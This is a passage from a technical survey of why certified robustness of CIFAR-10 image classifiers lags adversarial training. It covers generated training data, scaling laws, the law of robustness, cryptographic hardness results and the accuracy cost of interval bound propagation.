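This probably explains little of the gap. Without any of the faint components, an ordinary network still reaches 91%, only three points lower than with them. Lipschitz-bounded networks lose far more. Prach and Lampert built an architecture that reaches 93.2% standard accuracy with one setting of its loss function, and 76.8% standard and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. That 16-point drop in standard accuracy must come mostly from the robust network's failure to use information in the first 512 components. Fragile features may exist there too, as patterns across many pixels that no single direction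 captures, but this test cannot detect them.

The same experiment rules out some explanations that blame the architecture. Layers with a bounded Lipschitz constant can generalise about as well as ordinary ones when robustness is not required, and they can also fit the training set robustly. But they fail to classify new images both accurately and robustly.

### Generated images and adversarial training

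Researchers who want more than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set usually generate them with diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. A diffusion model trained only on that set adds no new photographs. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator on the real images and then trains a classifier on its output, so generated images can't reduce the number of real images that a problem requires. When generated images improve robustness, the real images already contained enough information, and earlier training methods had not extracted it.

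Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) trained with many generated images, using a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 47% in 2018. Better losses and larger networks account for part of the improvement, but they don't add real images either. A shortage of real images therefore can't have kept adversarial training below 50%.

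Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, pushed this further and reached the 74% mentioned earlier, with 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They also asked how far the approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images from seven generators of different quality, and fitted a formula to the results. With N parameters and D images, it is equivalent to

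loss = A / N^α + B × (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E × (1 + FID)^η

FID is a standard measure of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so a perfect generator has an FID of 0. The other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. Only better generated images can lower the third term. With a perfect generator, it falls to E, which Bartoldson and colleagues translate into an accuracy of about 90%.

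Reaching that point would require about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. They estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. They conclude that progress must come from more efficient training and better architectures, because scaling alone won't be enough.

The claim that progress is slow seems well supported, because raising the record by three points took enormous computation. The plateau is much less certain, because no network in the study came near 90%, and a slightly different formula could fit the same networks but level off somewhere else. The formula also describes only one type of network and training method, so its plateau isn't a limit on robust classification in general.

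Bartoldson and colleagues have a second argument for a limit near 90%. In a small study, they showed people the images AutoAttack produced against their best network, and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original labels. That is more than one would expect if a perturbation of 8/255 hardly ever changes what people see. The result probably depends on which network was attacked, since Gaziv and colleagues (2023) had found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. But even if the 10% estimate is correct, it doesn't cap the score at 90%, because a classifier gets full credit for keeping the original label, as with the altered MNIST digits.

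### Generated images and certified training

Certified methods also benefit from generated data, but they stop benefiting much sooner. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added images from Wang's generator to the training data of four Lipschitz-bounded designs. In every pass through the data, 70% of the images were generated and the rest were real. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the longest training runs, using the largest versions of LOT and GloroNet.

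| Design | Radius | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l-infinity distance net | l-infinity, 8/255 | 34.00 | 37.53 | 37.20 | 37.03 |
| SortNet, without dropout | l-infinity, 8/255 | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.52 | 41.78 |
| LOT | l2, 36/255 | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
| GloroNet | l2, 36/255 | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |

The first million generated images add three to five points, and the next nine million bring no measurable improvement. If a gain of five points per doubling had held for generated images, LOT would have gained more than twenty points from the first million.

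Two of the gains look larger than they are. When trained only on real images, SortNet scores highest with dropout, at 39.72%, so generated data adds about two points. Without generated data, the l-infinity distance net scores well below the 40.06% that Zhang and colleagues published for theirs, so part of its gain may only make up for a weaker set-up. Altstidl and colleagues could run each configuration only once, and they warn that even a different random seed can change certified accuracy by half a point to a point.

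For LOT, 698 test images gained a certificate, 573 of which the network had already classified correctly. Another 246 images lost their certificates.

Altstidl and colleagues cite results by Sven Gowal and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks, by contrast, gained about 2.5 points when the number of generated images rose from one million to 100 million. Brau and colleagues' 2026 survey states that the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks rises monotonically with the number of generated samples, but the table above doesn't support that beyond the first million.

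The levelling-off plausibly happened because there was little overfitting left for more images of the same kind to reduce. With enough generated images, standard accuracy was nearly the same on training and test images for all four designs. Longer training and larger networks still helped at that point, and longer training helped most consistently.

Larger networks seem to benefit more from generated data. The much larger LipNeXt gained 8.5 points from it at an l2 radius of 36/255. But some scores achieved with generated data may also reflect outside information. Prach and Lampert point out that Hu and colleagues, whose earlier network scored 78.1%, selected their generated data with a filter trained on 940 million images.

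For interval-based training, the evidence is poor. Altstidl and colleagues tried MTL-IBP at 8/255 and saw certified accuracy fall from 35.08% without generated images to 32.04% with 100,000 and to zero with five million. They conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data. But standard accuracy rose from 53.69% to 94.60% at the same time, which is what an ordinary network achieves. When interval bounds affect training substantially, standard accuracy is much lower, so the robust part of the loss probably had little or no effect, perhaps because the training schedule didn't suit the larger dataset. Altstidl and colleagues give no cause. Until someone repeats the experiment with a working schedule, it is weak evidence on whether interval-trained networks need more data.

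### Which part of the gap is a shortage of data?

At small l2 radii, a large part of the gap between certified and standard accuracy comes from having too few training examples. Prach and Lampert's Lipschitz-bounded network certifies 93% of its training images but 62% of its test images, so most of its test failures are failures to generalise. Its certified accuracy rises steadily with more training photographs, and generated images together with larger networks have raised certified accuracy above 80%.

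At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, the problem with certified networks is instead that they can't robustly fit their training data, which more data won't fix. With dropout and only the real images, SortNet's standard accuracy is 53.38% on the test set and 4.16 points higher on the training set, so its certified accuracy on the training set is at most about 58%. Without dropout this limit rises to 69%, but certified accuracy on the test set falls. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstands attacks on 93% of its training images at almost the same radius.

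Generated images have widened the gap between adversarial and certified training at 8/255. They helped adversarial training reach 74% accuracy under attack, while the best certified accuracy in these experiments rose to 41.78%, only 1.39 points above SortNet's published score. A shortage of usable training data explains much of the accuracy that adversarially trained networks lose at this radius, but very little of the 32-point gap between them and certified networks.

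## Does it need larger networks or more computation?

More data can't help if the network is too small to represent a robust classifier, or if training would take impossibly long to find one. Both can provably happen even when the classes are well separated. Each proof uses a specially built problem, so its relevance to CIFAR-10 depends on how closely the dataset's images resemble that problem.

### Fitting the training images is cheap

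*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for two classes, a ReLU network with about N × d parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can classify every training image robustly. Here N is the number of training images, d is the number of pixel values in each, and the count ignores logarithmic factors. The perturbation radius must be less than a quarter of the separation distance. On CIFAR-10 that limit is 13.5/255, so the usual radius of 8/255 is small enough, and N × d is about 154 million.

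*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) shows how the number of parameters needed for robustness depends on the ratio of the perturbation radius to half the separation distance. For l2 perturbations, robustness requires no extra parameters if the ratio is small enough, but with CIFAR-10's size and dimension the ratio would have to be below one in 14 million. At a radius of 36/255, the actual ratio is probably around 0.07, if the closest images of different classes are about 4 apart. At that ratio, the paper's construction needs roughly 12 million parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms.

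Their lower bounds are small at this scale. For l-infinity perturbations of 8/255, where the ratio is 0.30, the hardest datasets of CIFAR-10's size require at least 270 units in the first hidden layer, while a convolutional layer with 64 channels has 65,536 units on a 32 by 32 image. These results agree with the experiment by Yang and colleagues in which standard architectures fitted the training and test images almost perfectly under attack.

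### Classifying new images can take an exponentially large network

For new images, Li and colleagues prove that robustness can require a much larger network. As in Prach and Lampert's problem, one tiny feature reveals the label, so a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly when there is no attack, but a robust classifier has to use an arbitrary rule instead. The rule assigns +1 or −1 to every point on a regular grid in d − 1 dimensions, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with d. A network with few parameters can represent only a small share of the possible rules, so for some rules every network below an exponential size has a robust error above a fixed constant. A small network would fail even if the learner knew the rule, whereas in Prach and Lampert's version the learner lacks the data to discover it.

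With CIFAR-10's dimension and separation distance, the formula gives about 10^345 parameters. That number depends on treating all 3,072 pixel values as free to vary independently. Photographs probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the intrinsic dimension, and Li and colleagues prove that the exponent then depends on this smaller number, k. Their lower bound for this case is proportional to

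(s × √(d/k))^(−k/2)

where s is the separation distance. For CIFAR-10, s is 54/255. If k is 28, as the distances measured by Prach and Lampert suggest, the expression is far below 1, so the bound says nothing. It exceeds 1 only when k is above about 138.

This version also allows the attacker to move only along the surface, while a real attacker can change pixels in any direction. So it doesn't establish how large a network has to be for CIFAR-10, even if the estimate of k is correct.

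The bigger problem is that the proof needs only one rule that small networks can't represent, and almost all rules on a large grid have no pattern. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may have additional structure, but still conjecture that the size of practical networks is what limits robust test accuracy. The conjecture seems doubtful for photographs, whose labels surely follow patterns.

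### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on size that doesn't need a patternless rule. It concerns functions that fit noisy training labels and change slowly as the input moves. With n training examples, d input dimensions and p parameters, such a function must have

Lipschitz constant ≥ (g/σ) × √(n × d / p)

up to constants and logarithms. Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, and g is how far the training error lies below σ².

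The core of the proof is a counting argument, easiest to see with random labels of +1 and −1:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. Isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional spheres and normal distributions among others, means that a slowly changing function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. So it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. One of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
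2. To fit n random labels, the function has to produce its rare value on about half of them. The probability of this is at most about exp(−n × d/L²).
3. A model with p parameters behaves like a collection of about exp(p) different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore tiny unless p is at least about n × d/L².

For a constant L, the law requires about n × d parameters. Bubeck and Sellke show that n × (d + 1) are also enough in the cases they consider, because a model can store every training input with its label and put a smooth bump around each one. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) extends the law to classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance to the decision boundary, and again gets about n × d.

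For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or 153.6 million parameters, but this figure assumes far more robustness than the benchmarks require. Network size would otherwise seem a plausible explanation for the gap, since many networks in robustness research are smaller than this, though some are larger.

When inputs are about 1 apart, a Lipschitz constant near 1 protects against perturbations about as large as the distance between inputs. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 distance to the nearest image of another class is at least 8.2, which is 58 times the usual radius of 36/255. If that distance is the unit of length, L can be as high as 58, and n × d/L² falls to about 46,000 parameters. At an l2 radius of 1, the figure is about 2.3 million. This arithmetic ignores constants, but because L is squared, the law requires far fewer parameters when the radius is small.

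### Label noise

The law also applies only when labels are noisy. If the image fully determines the label, a small model might contain a smooth function that classifies every image correctly, and then no lower bound on size could hold. CIFAR-10 has little such noise, since a vision transformer classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. If 0.5% of labels were wrong at random, σ² would be about 0.02 for labels coded as +1 and −1. Even a network that fitted every label would then need only about a fiftieth of the parameters the law requires for completely random labels.

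von Berg and colleagues likewise assume that even the best classifier in the model makes some errors. Their sample-size condition can hold for 50,000 images only if this unavoidable error is above 1%. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggest reading the noise as the difficult part of the problem, measured by the test error of good ordinary classifiers. That may be a sensible intuition, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

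The law implies only that a small, smooth network can't push its training error below the noise level, which on CIFAR-10 is probably about one percent of the labels. SortNet, the best certified network at 8/255 among those trained only on real images, mislabels more than 40% of its training images, which is too many for the law to explain.

### Effective dimension

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so 3,072 is probably the wrong dimension. Bubeck and Sellke hope the law holds with a smaller effective dimension, and they prove this for certain curved surfaces. With an effective dimension of 28, n × d for CIFAR-10 is 1.4 million instead of 153.6 million.

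Estimates of this dimension vary widely. Bubeck and Sellke cite two estimates slightly above 10 for MNIST, while *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports 97, using a diffusion model. It reports only about 30 for the same images shrunk from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12.

Bubeck and Sellke's prediction for ImageNet depends on the choice of effective dimension, d. They calculate that good robust networks would need 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, when the largest robustly trained ones had 10^8 to 10^9. Networks might therefore simply have been too small for robust ImageNet classifiers to exist. The calculation assumes that d is a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 pixel values per image, but *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43. With d = 40 and n = 14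 million images, n × d is 560 million, about the size of networks that already existed.

Neither figure is reliable, because under Bubeck and Sellke's law a surface that occupies a small region behaves as if it had more dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke call their application of the law to real data highly speculative.

Later work has relaxed some of the law's conditions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves versions for weaker forms of isoperimetry, mixtures whose components differ, multiple outputs and dependent samples. All of these versions still assume label noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry, but its general bound for models with bounded weights loses the factor d. Under that bound, a constant Lipschitz constant requires only about n parameters, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

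### When no efficient algorithm can find the classifier

A robust classifier might also be small enough to store but impossible to find in a reasonable time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proposed this as one of four possible reasons for adversarial examples. The others were that no robust classifier exists, that finding one takes too much data, and that nobody has yet found the right algorithm.

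They first argue that a shortage of data is not the explanation. If a finite list of candidates includes a robust classifier, a learner with unlimited time can test every candidate on the training set, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The argument does not apply to Prach and Lampert's construction, because its list of candidates is so long that even the logarithm is exponential in the dimension.

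For data that neural networks could generate, Bubeck and colleagues find that the number of training examples needed is roughly proportional to the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. Image generators can have many millions of weights, so this result doesn't show that 50,000 photographs are enough.

They then construct a problem in which there is enough data to learn a robust classifier, but finding one is intractable for any algorithm that uses only averages over the data, as most common training methods do. The two classes look like the same random noise except in a few hidden directions. One extra coordinate reveals the label, but its value is small enough for an attacker to erase.

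*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) gives a construction that rules out every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The construction starts from a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn a string of bits x into a single bit F(x). Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict F(x) noticeably better than guessing.

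1. For class 0, take a random x and append F(x). For class 1, append the opposite digit. If x is 101 and F(x) is 1, the two messages are 1011 and 1010.
2. Protect the message with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant digits so that a decoder can undo changes. The simplest code repeats each digit three times, turning 1011 into 111 000 111 111, and decodes by majority vote. Degwekar and colleagues use better codes that recover the message even if an attacker changes an eighth of all the digits.
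3. Put the class label in front as one extra, unprotected digit.

An ordinary classifier reads the first digit and is always right. If an attacker sets that digit to 0 in every input, the classifier has to tell 1011 from 1010. Anyone with the key can do this with a fast, very robust classifier that decodes the message, computes F(x) and compares it with the last digit. Without the key, an efficient learner can do no better than chance.

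About 150 training examples are almost certainly enough to determine a 128-bit key, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. But there are about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, and testing them all at a billion per second would take around 10^22 years.

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already built a similar problem without the code. Degwekar and colleagues point out that the known efficient classifier for that problem could withstand only a constant number of changed digits. They also replace F with a function that is hard to compute even with the key. A robust classifier then still exists, but it is too slow to run.

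Degwekar and colleagues doubt that image recognition is like this. They prove that any problem with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, could be used to build cryptography, and they would find it very surprising if ordinary image tasks could be used this way. But their definition of "hard" is strict: it requires a single attack that reduces every efficiently learned classifier to roughly chance. CIFAR-10 isn't hard in that sense, because chance is 10% and adversarial training has reached 74% accuracy under attack. The proof doesn't rule out a milder difficulty in getting from 74% to 95%.

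### Signs of a limit in experiments

Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity isn't the current bottleneck, because a fully connected Lipschitz-bounded network certified almost all of its CIFAR-10 training images, even at an l2 radius of 1. If size were the limit, the network would fail to fit its training images robustly, and a larger one would do better on both training and test images. However, they expect larger networks to help once there is much more data.

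This doesn't refute Li and colleagues, whose theorems also predict that a network can fit the training images and fail on new ones. A better test is to add images until the network can no longer memorise them, then make the network larger. Altstidl and colleagues came close to this test in their experiments with generated images, and larger networks still scored higher. Size therefore seems to matter at small l2 radii once training images are plentiful. von Berg and colleagues found that the average distance to the decision boundary grew with network width on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neither result suggests that the required size is exponential.

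If computation were the limit, using more of it on the same photographs would produce a much better classifier. Zekai Wang and colleagues' gains from generated images loosely fit this, since they used no new photographs, but the better method may have mattered as much as the computation. Accuracy also rose gradually, whereas in the cryptographic problems it stays at chance until the learner finds the key. The amount of computation needed can still be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching about 90% accuracy would take 10^30 operations.

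At 8/255, network size alone is a poor explanation for the lower accuracy of certified networks. AD-CERT's student and its adversarially trained teacher use the same CNN7 architecture, yet the teacher is more accurate both with and without an attack. CNN7 can therefore represent a better classifier than the one certified training finds. It may still be too small to represent a classifier that is as accurate as the teacher and whose robustness a verifier can prove, since none of these theorems establishes how many parameters that would require.

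## Why does training on interval bounds cost accuracy?

Interval bounds are far too wide to certify an ordinary network's predictions. Training on the bounds narrows them by discouraging calculations in which positive and negative contributions cancel. Image classifiers need such calculations, for example to detect an edge as the difference between neighbouring pixels, so networks trained this way fit even their training images poorly. Newer methods apply interval bounds more lightly, which recovers much of the lost accuracy at a radius of 2/255 but very little at 8/255.

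Training on interval bounds can greatly reduce accuracy even at a very small radius. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a network in three ways on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, at an l-infinity radius of 1/255.

| Training | Standard (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
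| Ordinary | 51.16 | 0.00 | – |
| Adversarial | 48.48 | 29.97 | – |
| Interval bounds | 15.96 | 9.12 | 6.13 |

Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by less than three points, and interval training lowered it by 35.

### How intervals pass through a network

Interval bound propagation gives each neuron an interval with a centre and a radius. At the input, the centre is the pixel value and the radius is ε. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

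new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The signs don't affect the radius, because each input can move in either direction. A ReLU replaces a negative end of the interval with 0, so [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3].

Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds for one pass through the data with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. An earlier certified method with a tighter relaxation took two minutes.

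Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for a single neuron whose inputs vary independently. The excess width appears when a layer combines neurons whose values are linked. For example, suppose inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and let a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. Both a and b range over [−2, 2]. If the next layer computes a + b, x2 cancels and the result is 2 × x1, which ranges over [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4] because it allows a and b to equal 2 at the same time, but a can equal 2 only if both inputs are 1, and then b is 0.

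The next layer can also compute a − b, which equals 2 × x2. Its two outputs can then go through the same pair of layers again, and the excess compounds:

| Linear layers | True range of each output | Interval bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| 2 | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] |
| 4 | [−4, 4] | [−16, 16] |
| 6 | [−8, 8] | [−64, 64] |

After six layers the bounds are eight times too wide. Smaller weights don't help, because they shrink both columns by the same factor.

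This excess can prevent a robust image from being certified. If the margin of the correct class is 3 + a + b, its true minimum is 1, but the interval minimum is −1.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) define a network's tightness as the true width of its output range divided by the width of the computed interval, so a tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact. They calculate a tightness of 0.056 for a linear network with one hidden layer of 500 units and random weights, which means that before training, the intervals are about 18 times too wide.

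Tightness at the start of training falls with the square root of the width and exponentially with the depth. Under the formula for initial tightness, a seven-layer linear network with at least 500 units in every hidden layer has a tightness of at most 0.056³, which makes the intervals more than 5,000 times too wide. Two-layer ReLU networks start out only about 1.4 times tighter than two-layer linear networks.

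### What the interval loss does to the weights

To train on intervals, Gowal and colleagues compute the usual loss from the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bound on every other class's score. Suppose the score for "cat" lies between 2 and 5 and the score for "dog" between 1 and 3. The loss then treats a picture of a cat as if it had scored 2 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", even if "cat" scores higher than "dog" for every perturbation. Gradient descent can lower the loss by moving the two intervals apart or by narrowing them.

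Training with the full radius from the start doesn't work well, because an untrained network's intervals are very wide. Gowal and colleagues instead begin with a radius of zero and raise it slowly, while shifting half the weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss.

During training, the network adapts to interval bounds, so bounds that are far too loose for an ordinary network can become nearly exact for one trained on them. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, interval bounds certified 31.56% of test images on the trained network, and an exact solver that needs far more computation certified 32.04%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%.

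Mao and colleagues showed that intervals are exact in a linear network with one hidden layer only if, for each input and output, the input's contributions through the different hidden units all have the same sign. In the example above, x2 contributes +1 to a + b through a and −1 through b. Its true effect is 0, but interval arithmetic adds the sizes of the two contributions and gets 2.

This restricts what the network can compute. The combined effect of the two layers can be written as a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. If all the weights and table entries are non-zero, the intervals are exact only if the signs in one row and one column determine all the others. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, that leaves only 199 of the 10,000 signs free. One output then can't add two pixels while another subtracts one from the other, even though the sum may be useful for measuring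 brightness and the difference for finding an edge.

Trained networks don't have to satisfy this condition fully. Weights of zero allow exceptions, and in a ReLU network the condition applies only to the neurons that are active near a given image, so the signs can differ between images. But training on the interval loss pushes networks toward satisfying it. Mao and colleagues prove that, for linear networks and under fairly restrictive assumptions, tightness doesn't decrease when a small training step lowers the extra loss caused by the intervals.

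They also measured tightness in ReLU networks by treating the network as linear close to each image. The next table shows results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak interval penalty, and its accuracy figures come from the original IBP-R paper.

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard (%) | Certified (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
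| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At both radii, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. Certified accuracy also falls at 2/255, but at 8/255 it is highest for the two tightest networks. In tests on a smaller network over many radii, high tightness also lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and raised it at radii from 0.01 (about 2.6/255). The restriction therefore seems to bring little benefit at small radii but to be necessary, with current methods, at large ones.

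### Switching neurons off

A network can also narrow its intervals by making neurons inactive. If the upper end of a neuron's interval is below zero, its ReLU outputs 0 for every perturbation. The neuron then doesn't widen later intervals, but it also contributes nothing to classifying that image.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, measured the share of neurons that are active on unperturbed images. The share is 43% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, and is generally lower in certified networks. Whether a lower share hurts accuracy depends on the radius. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the MTL-IBP network has fewer active neurons than the plain IBP network but is more accurate. At radius 0.3, it has more active neurons than the IBP network and slightly higher standard accuracy.

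MNIST at a small radius probably doesn't need many active neurons. CIFAR-10 is harder, yet none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius of 8/255. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods don't use all the useful capacity at that radius. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether reactivating the neurons would raise accuracy.

### Poor results on the training images

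If these networks only failed to generalise, they would certify most of their training images. In 2023, Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and measured the share of training images they could certify with interval bounds. This share rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell. A deeper network can represent more functions, so a shortage of training images can't explain why it certifies fewer of them. Tightness also rose beyond seven layers, which suggests that the interval loss was restricting the weights more.

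Widening the standard CNN7 worked better than deepening it. As the width grew from half to 16 times the usual, certified accuracy on the training set kept rising, but by less and less, and tightness gradually fell.

Part of the reason may be that narrow layers widen intervals. Suppose images with many pixel values vary in only k directions. A linear network can compress each image to k numbers and restore it perfectly. But Mao and colleagues show that, for randomly oriented directions, passing intervals through the two layers multiplies their radius by about 0.64 × k, and even the tightest possible intervals grow by a factor of about 0.8 × √k. With k = 28, the dimension that Prach and Lampert's distances suggest for CIFAR-10, these factors are roughly 18 and 4. A layer as wide as the image could pass on every pixel value unchanged, so the intervals would not grow.

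Doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy on test images only slightly, from 62.84% to 63.28% at 2/255 and from 34.12% to 34.95% at 8/255. In Mao and colleagues' results, plain IBP fell from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255, although they write that extra width helped in all settings.

The tuning in CTBench also points to underfitting at the larger radius. Mao and colleagues found that published settings often overfit, so they increased a penalty on large weights until performance on the training images roughly matched performance on the test images. At 8/255, the best penalty for all six certified methods was zero. If training and test performance already matched without it, these networks certify not much more than 35% of their own training images, far fewer than the 93% on which Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood attacks.

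There is a little overfitting at 2/255. The best penalty raised plain IBP's certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, a gain smaller than the variation between random seeds.

Many of the images on which these methods fail can probably be classified robustly. At 8/255, all six CTBench networks failed to certify the same 5,206 of the 10,000 test images. The adversarially trained network with 74% accuracy under attack fails on only about 2,600 images, so it must classify at least half of those 5,206 robustly, unless the attacks missed many adversarial examples. Up to half of the 5,206 could still be hard for any method.

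### Mixing interval bounds with attacks

Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss and attacks underestimate it, so recent methods combine the two. The combined loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. This is acceptable because a separate verifier produces the certificates after training.

SABR computes interval bounds only over a small box of radius λ × ε around a point found by an attack. It reduces to plain IBP at λ = 1 and to adversarial training at λ = 0. For CIFAR-10, a box with λ = 0.1 covers only one part in 10^3072 of the volume of the full ball, so the method depends almost entirely on the attack finding the right place for the box.

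MTL-IBP keeps the full ball and weights the two losses instead:

loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

Even a small weight α on the interval loss can matter, because that loss has no upper limit. If the intervals allow a wrong class to score 500 higher than the correct one, the interval loss is about 500, and with α = 0.01 it still adds 5 to the total loss.

TAPS, a third variant, uses intervals for the first part of the network and adversarial attacks for the rest, so the excess from the intervals compounds only through the first part.

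In 2023, Mao and colleagues reduced the influence of the intervals in SABR by lowering λ alone, using a CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As λ fell from 1, standard and certified accuracy both rose, until tightness dropped below 0.5 at λ = 0.4. CTBench's sweeps of SABR, MTL-IBP and a combination of TAPS and SABR showed the same initial improvement. After certified accuracy peaked, it fell steeply while standard accuracy kept rising, because the verifier could prove fewer of the predictions robust.

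This is better evidence than a comparison between methods, since only one setting changes. It means that full interval training at 2/255 lowers both standard and certified accuracy by making the bounds tighter than verification requires. The optimum depends on the other settings, though. CTBench's best SABR network at 2/255 used λ = 0.1 with a training radius of 3/255.

Kaulen and colleagues found that λ and α were among the settings that most affected both standard and certified accuracy. Even plain IBP improved when their search assigned more of the training to the ordinary loss.

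The verifier makes up for the looser intervals. The next table, from CTBench, compares certification by intervals alone and by a complete verifier on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Training | Standard (%) | Certified by intervals (%) | Certified by complete verifier (%) | Under attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 28.22 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
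| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

Interval bounds certify almost none of the test images for the MTL-IBP network, although it has the highest certified accuracy in the table. A loss based only on intervals would count nearly 64% of the test images as failures even though the network provably classifies them robustly. Pure interval training therefore penalises robust networks, which was one of the two explanations left open for AD-CERT's drop in standard accuracy.

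The light use of interval bounds in training still makes the network easier to verify. Branch and bound only has to split on unstable neurons, which are active under some perturbations and inactive under others. By the interval bounds, at most 3.42% of the neurons in the MTL-IBP network are unstable at a perturbation radius of 2/255, compared with 1.26% in the IBP network. Both percentages are low enough for the complete verifier to prove or disprove robustness for most images.

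Lighter settings don't work at 8/255. CTBench's best MTL-IBP network used α = 0.5 there, compared with 0.01 at 2/255. Its best SABR network used λ = 0.7, which gives a box of radius 5.6/255, compared with 0.3/255 for the network trained at 2/255. Mao and colleagues found in 2023 that tightness depends mainly on the size of the box and hardly at all on the perturbation radius itself, so networks trained for 8/255 are restricted nearly as much as they would be by full interval training. This fits earlier comparisons, in which the newer methods had almost no advantage over plain IBP at 8/255.

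### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

AD-CERT's loss has the same form as MTL-IBP's, but in place of the attack loss it compares the student's output on an attacked image with the teacher's output on the original:

(1 − α) × difference between their class probabilities + α × interval loss

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, supplies the difference. The attack targets the student, since its weak points are the ones training has to fix.

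Melis and colleagues prove that the imitation term has the same effect as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. If the teacher gives a blurry picture 70% for "cat" and 25% for "dog", the student learns to give those probabilities under attack, rather than 100% for "cat". This may be an easier target for a network that interval bounds already restrict, although Melis and colleagues motivate the method mainly by the teacher's accuracy and robustness.

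CC-DIST uses both the attack and the interval bounds to compare the teacher's and student's internal features. AD-CERT does not use the teacher in the interval term, so the intervals serve only to make the student verifiable.

Training on interval bounds still lowers accuracy with both methods. AD-CERT uses the same interval-loss weights that CTBench uses for MTL-IBP, and its certified accuracy is at most about one percentage point higher. A better teacher signal improves the attack part of the loss, but at 8/255 the interval part still causes most of the drop in accuracy.

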